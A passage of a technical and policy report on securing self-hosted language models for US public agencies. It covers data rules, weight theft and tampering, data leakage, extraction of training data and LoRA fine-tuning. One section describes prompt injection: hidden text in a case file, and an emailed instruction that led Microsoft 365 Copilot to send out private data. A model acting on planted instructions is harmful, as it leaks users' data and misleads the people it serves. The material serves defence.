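The impact levels protect data in a cloud, whatever software runs there, while U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) addresses AI itself. It became law on 18 December 2025 and requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting.

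The definition of what needs protecting includes model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a system. A contractor might therefore have to guard a model's weights even if the model had never processed any defence data. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to what national security systems receive. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

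Once the framework exists, the department must change its purchasing rules to bind anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a contract "or other agreement". That wording could cover a university that trains a model for the department under a research agreement, but it wouldn't cover one that downloads a model for its own students.

Contractors have no framework to comply with yet. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, due by 16 June 2026. *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide the consultancy Elevate Consult published about a month or more after that date, described the framework as still in development. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), called for a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August.

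Congress also told the department to build the framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which the department checks that contractors protect its information. The department suspended the next phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took years to finalise, so the AI framework could easily be slow too.

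### Controlled information in funded research

A university that receives CUI for a defence project has to meet the 110 requirements of a NIST standard, SP 800-171. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the university assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance every year. The phase that would have introduced outside certification from 10 November 2026 is suspended, but the 110 requirements remain in force.

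Suppose a university engineering department wants to fine-tune a model on controlled test reports. The standard requires the university to restrict the server to authorised people, ask for a second factor at sign-in, log activity, protect the data with government-validated encryption, and wipe disks before disposal. The university must also stop information from passing between users through shared resources. On a research cluster, where different teams' jobs run one after another on the same accelerator, this means clearing the accelerator's memory between jobs. If the university rents a cloud for the work, the cloud must meet FedRAMP Moderate or an equivalent standard. The US Department of Defense explained equivalency in a 2024 memo, reported in *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Offerings* (Edwards, 2024).

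Universities complain that the standard suits defence factories better than campuses. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) sets out the case that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, made to the department. Research often takes place in open buildings where students also have classes, and projects span institutions and countries. EDUCAUSE argues that documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures, and that some controls assume an institution runs its own hardware when it relies on a cloud company.

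EDUCAUSE also warns about relying on self-assessment. A university that wrongly certifies itself may be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who make false statements. EDUCAUSE wants protection for institutions that followed published guidance in good faith. It represents the institutions that pay for compliance, but it makes a credible complaint that defence officials sometimes put CUI clauses into contracts that involve no CUI. A research office should challenge such a clause before it buys a separate GPU cluster.

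Other funders have similar conditions. Since January 2025, for example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has expected researchers who use its controlled-access human genomic data to meet SP 800-171.

### Criminal justice records

The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division runs national databases of fingerprints, criminal histories and wanted people. Its CJIS Security Policy applies to everyone with access to information from these databases, including a city's technology department and any contractor. A police department that wants to use a model to summarise case files must require a second factor at sign-in, keep logs, and either keep the server in a physically secure place or encrypt the data. Anyone who can reach the unencrypted information without an escort needs a fingerprint-based background check. Contractors must also sign a security addendum. Cloud storage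 must be in the United States, its territories, tribal lands or Canada.

With ordinary cloud storage, police can encrypt files and keep the keys, so the cloud company's staff can't read them. This works less well for a language model, because the server normally has to decrypt a case file before the model can process it, and an administrator might then be able to read it. The police department has to find out which of the host's staff have such access and have them screened. If the department hosts the model itself, those staff are its own employees, many of whom may already have been screened.

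The FBI doesn't certify products under this policy. A designated agency in each state oversees local compliance, and both that agency and the FBI carry out audits about every three years. A vendor that calls itself "CJIS compliant" is therefore giving only its own assessment until the state agency agrees.

The policy also requires a cloud company to give metadata derived from unencrypted criminal justice information the same protection as the information itself, and bars the company from using that metadata for advertising or other commercial purposes. A vendor would have great difficulty reconciling this ban with training its commercial model on police prompts.

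### Federal tax data

IRS Publication 1075 binds state and local agencies that receive federal tax information, which means returns and related information that come from the IRS, directly or through another agency such as the Social Security Administration. The income figure on a pay slip that a claimant hands to the benefits office isn't federal tax information, but the same figure is if it arrives through a data match with the IRS.

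The 2021 edition of Publication 1075 requires an agency to notify the IRS at least 45 days before moving tax data into a cloud. The cloud must have FedRAMP authorization, and nobody outside the United States, its territories, embassies or military bases may have access to the data. The requirements for an agency's own server include background investigations for staff, encryption and strict limits on access. The agency must keep audit records for seven years and report a suspected breach within 24 hours. The IRS sends reviewers to inspect, and an employee who discloses tax data unlawfully can go to prison.

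Federal law also limits what an agency can do with the data, however secure the server. The provision for benefit programmes, section 6103(l)(7) of the tax code, lets agencies use the data only to determine whether someone is eligible and for how much. That arguably covers writing a letter to explain a change in someone's payment, but it is much harder to argue that it covers training a model to write better letters to other people.

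The same provision lists the government agencies that may receive the data but, unlike the child support provision, doesn't mention their contractors. The benefits agency should therefore settle with the IRS whether a chatbot vendor may handle the data. Self-hosting with the agency's own staff would avoid the problem.

### Health records

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle records for them. A state Medicaid agency counts as an insurer. An office that handles only food or cash assistance usually isn't covered, even if its files contain medical notes. State law and the benefit programme's own confidentiality rules may still protect those files.

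HIPAA's Security Rule requires the institution to analyse the risks to its electronic records, control access to them, record who uses the system and protect data in transit. The rule doesn't include a list of approved machines, and the government doesn't issue HIPAA certificates. For a model server, the risk analysis should cover the prompt queue, temporary files, backups and any copy of the training set on an engineer's laptop. Staff should also give the model only the information needed for the task. For example, a letter about a missed form probably doesn't require the claimant's diagnosis.

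An outside host needs a contract called a business associate agreement. Federal guidance from 2016 applies this requirement even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. The agreement limits what the host can do with the records, so a vendor can't train its general model on them just because they passed through its servers. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the records if feasible.

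An agency can also train on de-identified records, which HIPAA no longer restricts. It can de-identify them by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and account numbers, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify people from what remains. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first method is difficult with free text, because a caseworker's note about "the only dentist in town" identifies someone without naming them.

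### Student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive money from the Education Department. It protects education records, which are records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. If an adviser pastes a transcript into a chatbot and the system stores the conversation, the log may well be an education record too. Students could then ask to see it and to have errors corrected.

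FERPA's security requirements are light. It has no equivalent of the 110 requirements for CUI, and a university must use "reasonable methods" to limit staff to the records they need for their work. The university can share records with an AI vendor without students' consent if the vendor does a job that staff would otherwise do and the university directly controls how the vendor uses the records. The vendor can't use them for its own purposes. Running an open-weight model on campus removes the vendor, but a research group still needs consent, properly de-identified text, or one of FERPA's exceptions to train on student essays, even if they are already on the university's computers.

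Student aid offices need to be more careful because their files may include IRS data, which federal tax law also covers.

### GovRAMP, Texas and institutions that host for themselves

States and cities that buy cloud services can use GovRAMP, a nonprofit scheme called StateRAMP until 2025. It works much like FedRAMP, with outside assessors and a public list of services, but each government decides whether to require it.

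Texas requires state agencies and public universities, with some exceptions, to use cloud services certified under its TX-RAMP programme. Level 1 certification is for public information and low-impact systems, and level 2 is for confidential data in more important systems. Texas also accepts FedRAMP and GovRAMP certifications, so a vendor that has one does not need another assessment. A service can have provisional certification for up to 18 months while its vendor works towards full certification.

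None of these schemes certifies a model that a Texas university runs on its own server. State regulations still require the university to follow a catalogue of security controls based on NIST's. In general, a self-hosting institution has to do the assessor's work itself. It should list the kinds of data the machine will hold, apply the strictest rule for each control, and ask someone outside the project to test the result. A named official should then accept the remaining risk in writing and review it when the model or its use changes.

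IRS reviewers and CJIS auditors regularly check systems that hold federal tax or criminal justice data. Federal health and student privacy investigators usually come after a complaint or a breach, so a weak system that holds only health or student records could run for years before anyone notices the problem.

### The benefits agency's prompts, logs and weights

The state benefits agency may have several of these types of record in one case file. Suppose it runs Medicaid, gets some income figures from the IRS and wants to self-host a model that drafts letters. The table shows how the two main sets of rules would apply.

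| | Income data from the IRS | Medical notes in a Medicaid file |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and draft letters | Only staff who need the data for the case may see them | Staff should include only what the letter needs |
| Server logs | Any log that copies the text is tax data; access records stay for seven years | Any log that copies the text is a health record; the system must record its use |
| Training set | Use must fit the benefit programme's legal purpose | The agency's own operations may justify it; Medicaid rules limit use to running the programme |
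| Fine-tuned weights | Not settled | Not settled |

A full transcript of every prompt would leave the agency with a second archive of tax and medical data to protect. It's better to log who used the model, when, and for which case, and to keep the text out of routine logs. The draft letters belong in the case file, where the existing rules apply.

Weights are much harder to classify, because Publication 1075, HIPAA, FERPA and the CJIS policy don't specify whether weights trained on protected records are themselves protected records. Models can sometimes reproduce their training text, so the question matters as soon as the agency wants to share its model with another state.

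Publication 1075 gives the best argument for treating the weights as tax data. Its definition includes information that an agency creates and "derives" from IRS data, and an agency may not mask tax data to escape the rules. Fine-tuned weights derive from their training set in an ordinary sense. But the tax code excludes data that nobody can associate with a particular taxpayer, directly or indirectly, and each weight is a number that reflects thousands of letters and usually does not refer to any one person. HIPAA and FERPA also depend largely on whether information identifies a person.

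Both arguments depend on whether someone could extract a claimant's details from the model. If a prompt makes it produce Mrs Alvarez's income, it's difficult to maintain that the weights contain nothing about her. Failed attempts don't prove that her details are absent, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts. Extraction is also the test in the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, under which a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, by any means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant.

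The US funder NIH has adopted a firmer rule for its own data. In a 2025 notice, it told researchers not to share generative models trained on its controlled-access genomic data with people outside the approved project, or keep them after the project ends, because the models might leak the data. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model that was trained improperly. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face recognition models after accusing it of deceiving users about their photos. The deletion was a penalty for deception and didn't establish that the models were personal records.

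Until the IRS and the health department decide, the agency should protect the weights as strictly as the most sensitive record in the training set, with the same server, access list and disposal rules, and no public release. This would protect the claimants, but it wouldn't make the training lawful if the IRS data was never available for that purpose.

A better plan is to keep the real records out of training. Staff could write several hundred letters about invented households, with realistic incomes and deadlines, and fine-tune the model on those. When a caseworker needs a letter, the program would supply the real facts in the prompt. The model can still learn the agency's style, and the agency could share the fine-tuned model without revealing anyone's income.

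### Cloud certification in other countries

Some governments leave more of the decision to the buyer. Britain has no equivalent of a FedRAMP certification for ordinary government work. The National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 cloud security principles, suppliers explain how they meet them, and the department buying the service judges the answers. In Australia, assessors endorsed by a government programme called IRAP test a cloud against the government's security manual, and each agency decides for itself using their report. Australia stopped keeping a central list of certified clouds in 2020. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies clouds under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which also restricts ownership to protect data from foreign law. A provider must have its headquarters in the European Union, and shareholders from outside the EU can hold no more than 24% individually or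 39% together. American cloud companies can't meet those ownership rules, so some license their technology to European-owned operators, which can then host AI services for the French state.

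## What does a model need beyond ordinary cloud security?

A server that runs a language model needs the same patches, access lists, encryption and logs as any other government server. But it also stores the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can check by reading, and the model may follow instructions in any text it receives, including a claimant's letter. How much extra protection the server needs depends on whether the weights are secret, whether anyone could alter them, and what data passes through the model or went into its training.

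### What is worth protecting

Secrecy matters for closed and unreleased models because anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off the filters the developer put around them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Keeping the base weights of an open-weight model secret is pointless, because an intruder who stole the benefits agency's copy would have a file that anyone can get for free. Casper and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's two open-weight models had more than 3 million downloads a month.

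The agency still has to protect the integrity of its copy, because an altered model could give claimants the wrong appeal deadline in fluent English. It also has to protect its prompts, logs and training data. If it has fine-tuned the model on case files, the changes may be stored in an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter is not public and may contain traces of the files.

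| | A vendor's closed model | The agency's copy of a public base model | An adapter trained on case files |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone copies it | The vendor loses a valuable secret, and the thief can remove the safeguards | No harm | Claimants' details may leak |
| If someone alters it | Every customer may get bad answers | Claimants may get bad letters | Claimants may get bad letters |

### Theft and alteration

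Model weights can leak without a break-in, from an organization that received them legitimately. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public download site, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. A government body that holds a vendor's closed weights is in the same position as that customer, so it should keep few copies and let few people read them.

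Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, in which a competitor imitates the model by training a smaller one on its answers. The competitor needs only an account, so the vendor has to look for signs of distillation in its customers' usage.

Alteration is harder to notice than theft. An intruder who can write to the agency's disk could replace the model file with a slightly different one, and the server would start normally. The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, which changes if even one weight changes. The agency records the fingerprint when it approves the model. The server recomputes it each time it loads the file and doesn't start if the two differ. The agency should keep the approved fingerprint somewhere that the server's administrators can't edit. It should also fingerprint the adapter and the standing instructions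 that go with every prompt, because changing one line of those instructions could affect every letter. A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the agency downloaded it.

The check also doesn't cover changes to the weights in memory after loading. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a program on an Nvidia A6000 accelerator could flip single bits in another program's data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. One flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. The effect can be this large because, in the common 16-bit format they used, flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by 65,536. The attacker's program has to run on the same accelerator, so this is mainly a concern for shared research clusters. Turning on the accelerator's error correction prevents the demonstrated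 attack but slows the accelerator by up to about 10%.

### Flaws in the serving software

Serving software is young and changes quickly. In April 2025 the developers of vLLM, the program from the agency's first trial, disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. An optional component for moving data between machines accepted network messages in a format called pickle, which can carry code that runs as soon as the receiver opens the message. Anyone who could reach that component over the network could take over the server. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo reported similar flaws in serving software from several companies, including Meta and Nvidia, and found that projects had copied the unsafe code from one another.

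An intruder who controls the serving software can read prompts after the server decrypts them and can copy any adapter in memory. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this. The agency should install fixes within days and block outside access to the network ports that the serving machines use to communicate with each other.

### Leakage between users

One user's text can leak to another without an attacker. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The model did not cause the leak, and an email service could have had the same bug.

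Other leaks are more specific to AI servers. A server may store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the second reply faster. An attacker with an account can send a guess, such as "Decision letter for Maria Alvarez", and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that someone has recently sent the same words. In 2025, Stanford researchers tested commercial services and found seven providers that shared such a cache among all their customers. The attacker has to guess the text, so the method works better for confirming a suspicion than for reading a file. The agency can prevent this leak by giving each office a separate cache, which vLLM supports, but it loses some speed.

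Accelerator memory can also leak data between programs. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that one program could read data left behind by another on some chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and used this to reconstruct a language model's answers. Nvidia's chips were not affected. The SP 800-171 requirement to keep information from passing through shared resources covers this problem, though it was written with ordinary computers in mind.

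### Hostile text in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions, but nothing in the software enforces that priority. A model reading a case file could therefore follow an instruction hidden in white type in a landlord's letter, and state that the tenant's benefits have ended.

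The damage an attacker can do through a model depends on what the model can access. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering an unrelated question, it could send private data to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

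Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this type of attack may never be fully preventable. If it is right, filters for hostile text are useful, but the agency shouldn't depend on them. The agency can limit the harm more reliably by giving the model only one case file at a time and blocking it from accessing the web or sending anything. The worst outcome is then a bad letter, which a caseworker may catch before it goes out.

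### Recovering records from a trained model

The previous section left open whether fine-tuned weights count as protected records. The answer depends largely on what information someone could extract from them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 passages that were unusually predictable for the model against its training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorised, including some with people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorise more, that passages repeated more often in the training data are more likely to be memorised, and that including a longer piece of the original text in the prompt makes the rest easier to recover.

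These results are worrying for fine-tuning on case files because the agency's model is about 20 times the size of the largest GPT-2, training usually goes through a small set of letters several times, and a former employee may know how a letter begins. However, in 2022 Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues found that small adapters were less vulnerable to the known extraction attacks than some other ways of fine-tuning. They used models far smaller than the agency's, so the agency should measure how vulnerable its own model is.

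It can do so with a method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Before training, staff add a letter to an invented claimant with a random nine-digit case number. After training, they measure how likely the model finds that number compared with all the other possible numbers:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so if the model ranks the planted one first, the exposure is about 30 and the model has memorised it. If the number is in the middle of the ranking, the exposure is 1, which is what guessing would typically give. In practice, staff would estimate the rank from a sample. The test is more sensitive than asking the model for the number, because it can detect partial memorisation before the model writes the number out. But a low score for a few planted letters doesn't prove that the model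 has memorised none of the real ones. An unusual letter, or one saved in the training folder six times, may be easier to recover.

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. During training, the software caps how much any one example can change the weights and then adds random noise. This puts a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether a particular example was in the training set. More noise gives a tighter limit but usually a worse model. The agency would also have to treat all of a household's letters as one example, because a guarantee that covers single letters gives weaker protection to a family that received ten of them. Training on invented households, as the previous section suggested, avoids most of this work.

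### How long a copy takes

Weights are large, which makes them slow to steal over a network. A defender can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data may leave the server. The copying time is simple to work out, with a factor of eight because file sizes are in bytes and network speeds are in bits:

time in seconds = size in megabytes × 8 ÷ speed in megabits per second

The table compares the benefits agency's 60-gigabyte model with other things on the same server, assuming about four bytes of text per token.

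| What an intruder copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at 16 bits | 60 GB | 80 minutes | 5.6 days |
| Base model reduced to 4 bits | 15 GB | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Log of 100,000 prompts, 4,000 tokens each | 1.6 GB | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| Adapter trained on case files | 100 MB | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| One case file of 4,000 tokens | 16 KB | About a thousandth of a second | 0.13 seconds |

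A strict limit on outbound data is practical because letters are short. If 100 caseworkers each receive a draft at 50 tokens a second, the server sends only about 0.16 megabits of text a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second would leave room for that traffic, and copying the full base model would take more than five days, which gives the agency time to notice. Anthropic announced outbound limits in May 2025 for the systems that hold its weights, and such limits make good sense for a company with secret models.

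Limits on network speed help the benefits agency much less. The public base model is the only file that would take days to copy, and anyone can already download it. An intruder needs only the adapter, which would take 13 minutes to copy and works with a fresh copy of the base model. A patient intruder could also send the adapter out in small pieces that look like letters. Nor would a limit on network speed stop a technician with a USB drive, who could copy all 60 gigabytes in two and a half minutes at 400 megabytes a second.

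To protect the adapter and the logs, the agency should restrict where the server can send data as well as how fast. It could allow the server to reply only to the caseworkers' application and have any other outbound connection trigger an alarm. Ordinary staff accounts shouldn't be able to read the adapter file.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue covers much of the above in general terms, with controls for file integrity, network boundaries, access and patching. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system by selecting the relevant controls and adding guidance on how to apply them. For a model server, an overlay might require integrity checks to cover adapters as well as programs.

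NIST began a project to write AI overlays in 2025. On 20 October 2026 it changed the project's name, because a September executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned overlays:

- adapting and using generative models, such as a language model that works as an assistant
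- using and fine-tuning predictive models
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security for AI developers

The benefits agency needs the overlay on generative models, but NIST's page has no draft of it. After a concept paper in August 2025, NIST published only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), in January 2026. The outline covers predictive models, such as those that score applications. NIST had planned to release the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, so the project is well behind schedule.

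The overlays won't be binding in themselves. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them. Federal agencies must still follow the underlying catalogue, and an agency or a programme such as FedRAMP could make an overlay compulsory by adopting it. Until then, an official who signs an ATO for a model server has to decide how each general control applies to weights and prompts.

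### Advice from the allied cyber agencies

The most practical guidance for a self-hosting agency is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in April 2024 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own machines or in a private cloud. It advises them to check models with hashes and digital signatures, store weights in a tightly restricted zone, protect the interfaces that software uses to access the weights, and retest the system after any change. A companion guide from May 2025 covers the data that AI systems train on and use.

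No agency has to follow this advice. A good deal of it covers protecting weights from theft, which an institution with an unmodified public model can skip, but the parts on integrity and access still apply.

### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, set out five security levels for companies with valuable secret models. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

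| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

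RAND identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from bribing staff to stealing hardware, and recommended measures for each security level. Many of the measures are simple, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored places. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that getting there would require help from national security agencies.

The levels have no legal force, but some developers use them. Google refers to RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from AI, when deciding how well to protect models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic's stronger security standard, which has applied to some models since May 2025, is meant to stop criminal groups but not the most capable state attackers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Defense Department, the NSA and others to work with industry on the security of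 data centres and advanced AI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says this could include joint testing and technical support. RAND asked for this kind of help, but the memorandum doesn't show that anyone has reached level 5.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The reasoning is the same as in the benefits agency's case, that guarding a model achieves little when a better one is free.

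| Rules or guidance | State in late 2026 | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 controls | In force | Federal agencies |
| NIST's AI overlays | One outline, for predictive models | Nobody, unless an agency or programme adopts them |
| Allied agencies' deployment advice | Published in 2024 | Nobody |
| RAND's security levels | Published in 2024 | Nobody |
| Security duty in the EU's AI Act | In force | Developers of the most capable models |
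| Section 1513 of the US defence act | Framework still in development at last report | Defence contractors, once rules exist |

### Executive Order 14409 and models on loan to the government

The US government may also have to guard weights it does not own. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release (Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

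The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It doesn't define "appropriate" or mention weights. A developer could provide access through an API and keep the weights, or it could hand over a copy, which would need far stronger protection. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the order left the safeguards for weights and trade secrets to be settled later. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from a federal system would need a separate agreement or another law to make a claim.

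The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed at the White House, who said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would store the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses them. These measures are sensible and resemble RAND's, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are. For example, "high-security" could mean a locked room without a network connection or a well-run commercial cloud.

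Theft carries higher stakes here than for an ordinary copy of a product. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies already give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre some models with weakened safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do. Such a version would be especially useful to a thief. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

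Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. There can be good reasons to keep the details of a secure facility secret, but they don't obviously apply to the general obligations the government accepts. Companies that weren't invited to the White House meetings had no way to learn what those obligations were.

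Developers may also have little power to insist on better protection. The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events may make a company hesitate to refuse access over storage arrangements it dislikes, though they don't prove that it must join the framework.

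Open models are outside the framework, which reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A state that downloads one therefore can't assume that the government tested it under this process. The administration has considered separate measures for Chinese open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one was a 2025 order that would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. What to do about those models was still unresolved in August 2026.

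## How are released weights adapted, and what does it take?

A general model that the benefits agency downloads can already write a clear letter, but it lacks this year's income limits and the agency's own practices, such as putting the appeal deadline in the first paragraph and never promising a refund. Facts such as income limits are usually best supplied as text with each request, because the limits change every January and retraining could take months. Retraining is mostly useful for habits such as layout, tone and caution about promises, which change slowly.

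### Instructions in the prompt

The lightest method is a page of standing instructions that the agency's software adds to every request, such as "State the appeal deadline in the first paragraph." Adding two or three sample letters often helps more than adding instructions, because the model tends to continue patterns in its input. The weights stay the same, so a supervisor can edit the page and see different letters the same day.

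Smaller models need more detailed prompts. *Running open LLM models*, by the British civic technology charity mySociety, reports that an open model with 7 billion parameters needed more detail than OpenAI's models had. Long prompts also take up memory and time on every request, and a model may follow most of the instructions but miss one.

### Retrieval

For retrieval, software splits the agency's manuals into passages and indexes them. When a caseworker asks for a letter, the software searches the index and puts the few best-matching passages in the prompt. It gets the claimant's figures from the case database in the same way.

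Without these passages, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which included many states' rules from many years. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) sets out a test for the resulting errors. It asks models for three income limits for public health coverage in each of 51 jurisdictions (153 questions), then checks whether a wrong answer is the state's own outdated figure or another state's current one. A caseworker could easily miss either error, since both figures are real limits.

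Retrieval only helps if the search finds the right passage. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, collected 51 federal benefit rules and wrote 25 questions about them, each once in official language and once in plain English. A standard keyword search put the right rule in its top five results for all 25 official versions but for only 11 of the plain ones. For example, people ask about "food stamps", which the rules call the "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program". Adding a hand-made list of equivalent terms raised the plain-English result from 11 to 20, but Sapru wrote the list and the questions by the same process, so the list would probably do less well on real questions. Search systems that compare meanings instead of words should narrow the gap, but Sapru didn't test them. The agency's caseworkers already use official terms, so this problem would affect a public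 chatbot more than the letter-drafting tool.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) tested a question-answering system on 300 questions about AI policy documents. Fine-tuning the search component improved several measures of search quality but did not consistently improve the final answers. The agency should therefore judge its system by the letters it produces.

### Adapters

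Fine-tuning changes how the model itself behaves. The training software takes a prompt and the letter that a good caseworker would write, works out how probable the model finds each token of that letter, and makes small adjustments that raise those probabilities. In other words, it tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the letter | prompt and letter so far)

An adapter does this while the original weights stay fixed. Most of a language model's weights sit in grids, or matrices, that multiply whatever passes through a layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each original matrix W₀:

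W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training changes only A and B. The rank r sets their smaller dimension, and the constant α scales what they add to the original weights. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16, so the software trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. When the model runs, A reduces 4,096 input values to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model until training begins.

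*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized sets of examples, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did, provided they covered all the layers and used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times higher. They fell behind when the examples held more information than the adapter could store. Baseten, which sells model hosting, found the same limit in its tests, where ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples while most other ranks kept pace. An agency with a few thousand letters is unlikely to need a rank above 16.

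LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices. Two models that write equally good letters might therefore behave differently on a request that wasn't in their training data.

A rank-16 adapter covering every layer of a 30-billion-parameter model has roughly 100 million numbers, or 200 megabytes. One server can keep several adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request, so the agency could use one for letters and another for sorting mail without a second copy of the 60-gigabyte base model.

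### Full fine-tuning and the memory it needs

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that steady the adjustments. For the agency's model, that comes to 480 gigabytes. Training an adapter requires gradients, precise copies and running averages only for the adapter's own 100 million numbers.

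| Job, for 30 billion weights | Memory before working memory | Realistic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Run at 4 bits | 15 GB | One 24 GB consumer graphics card |
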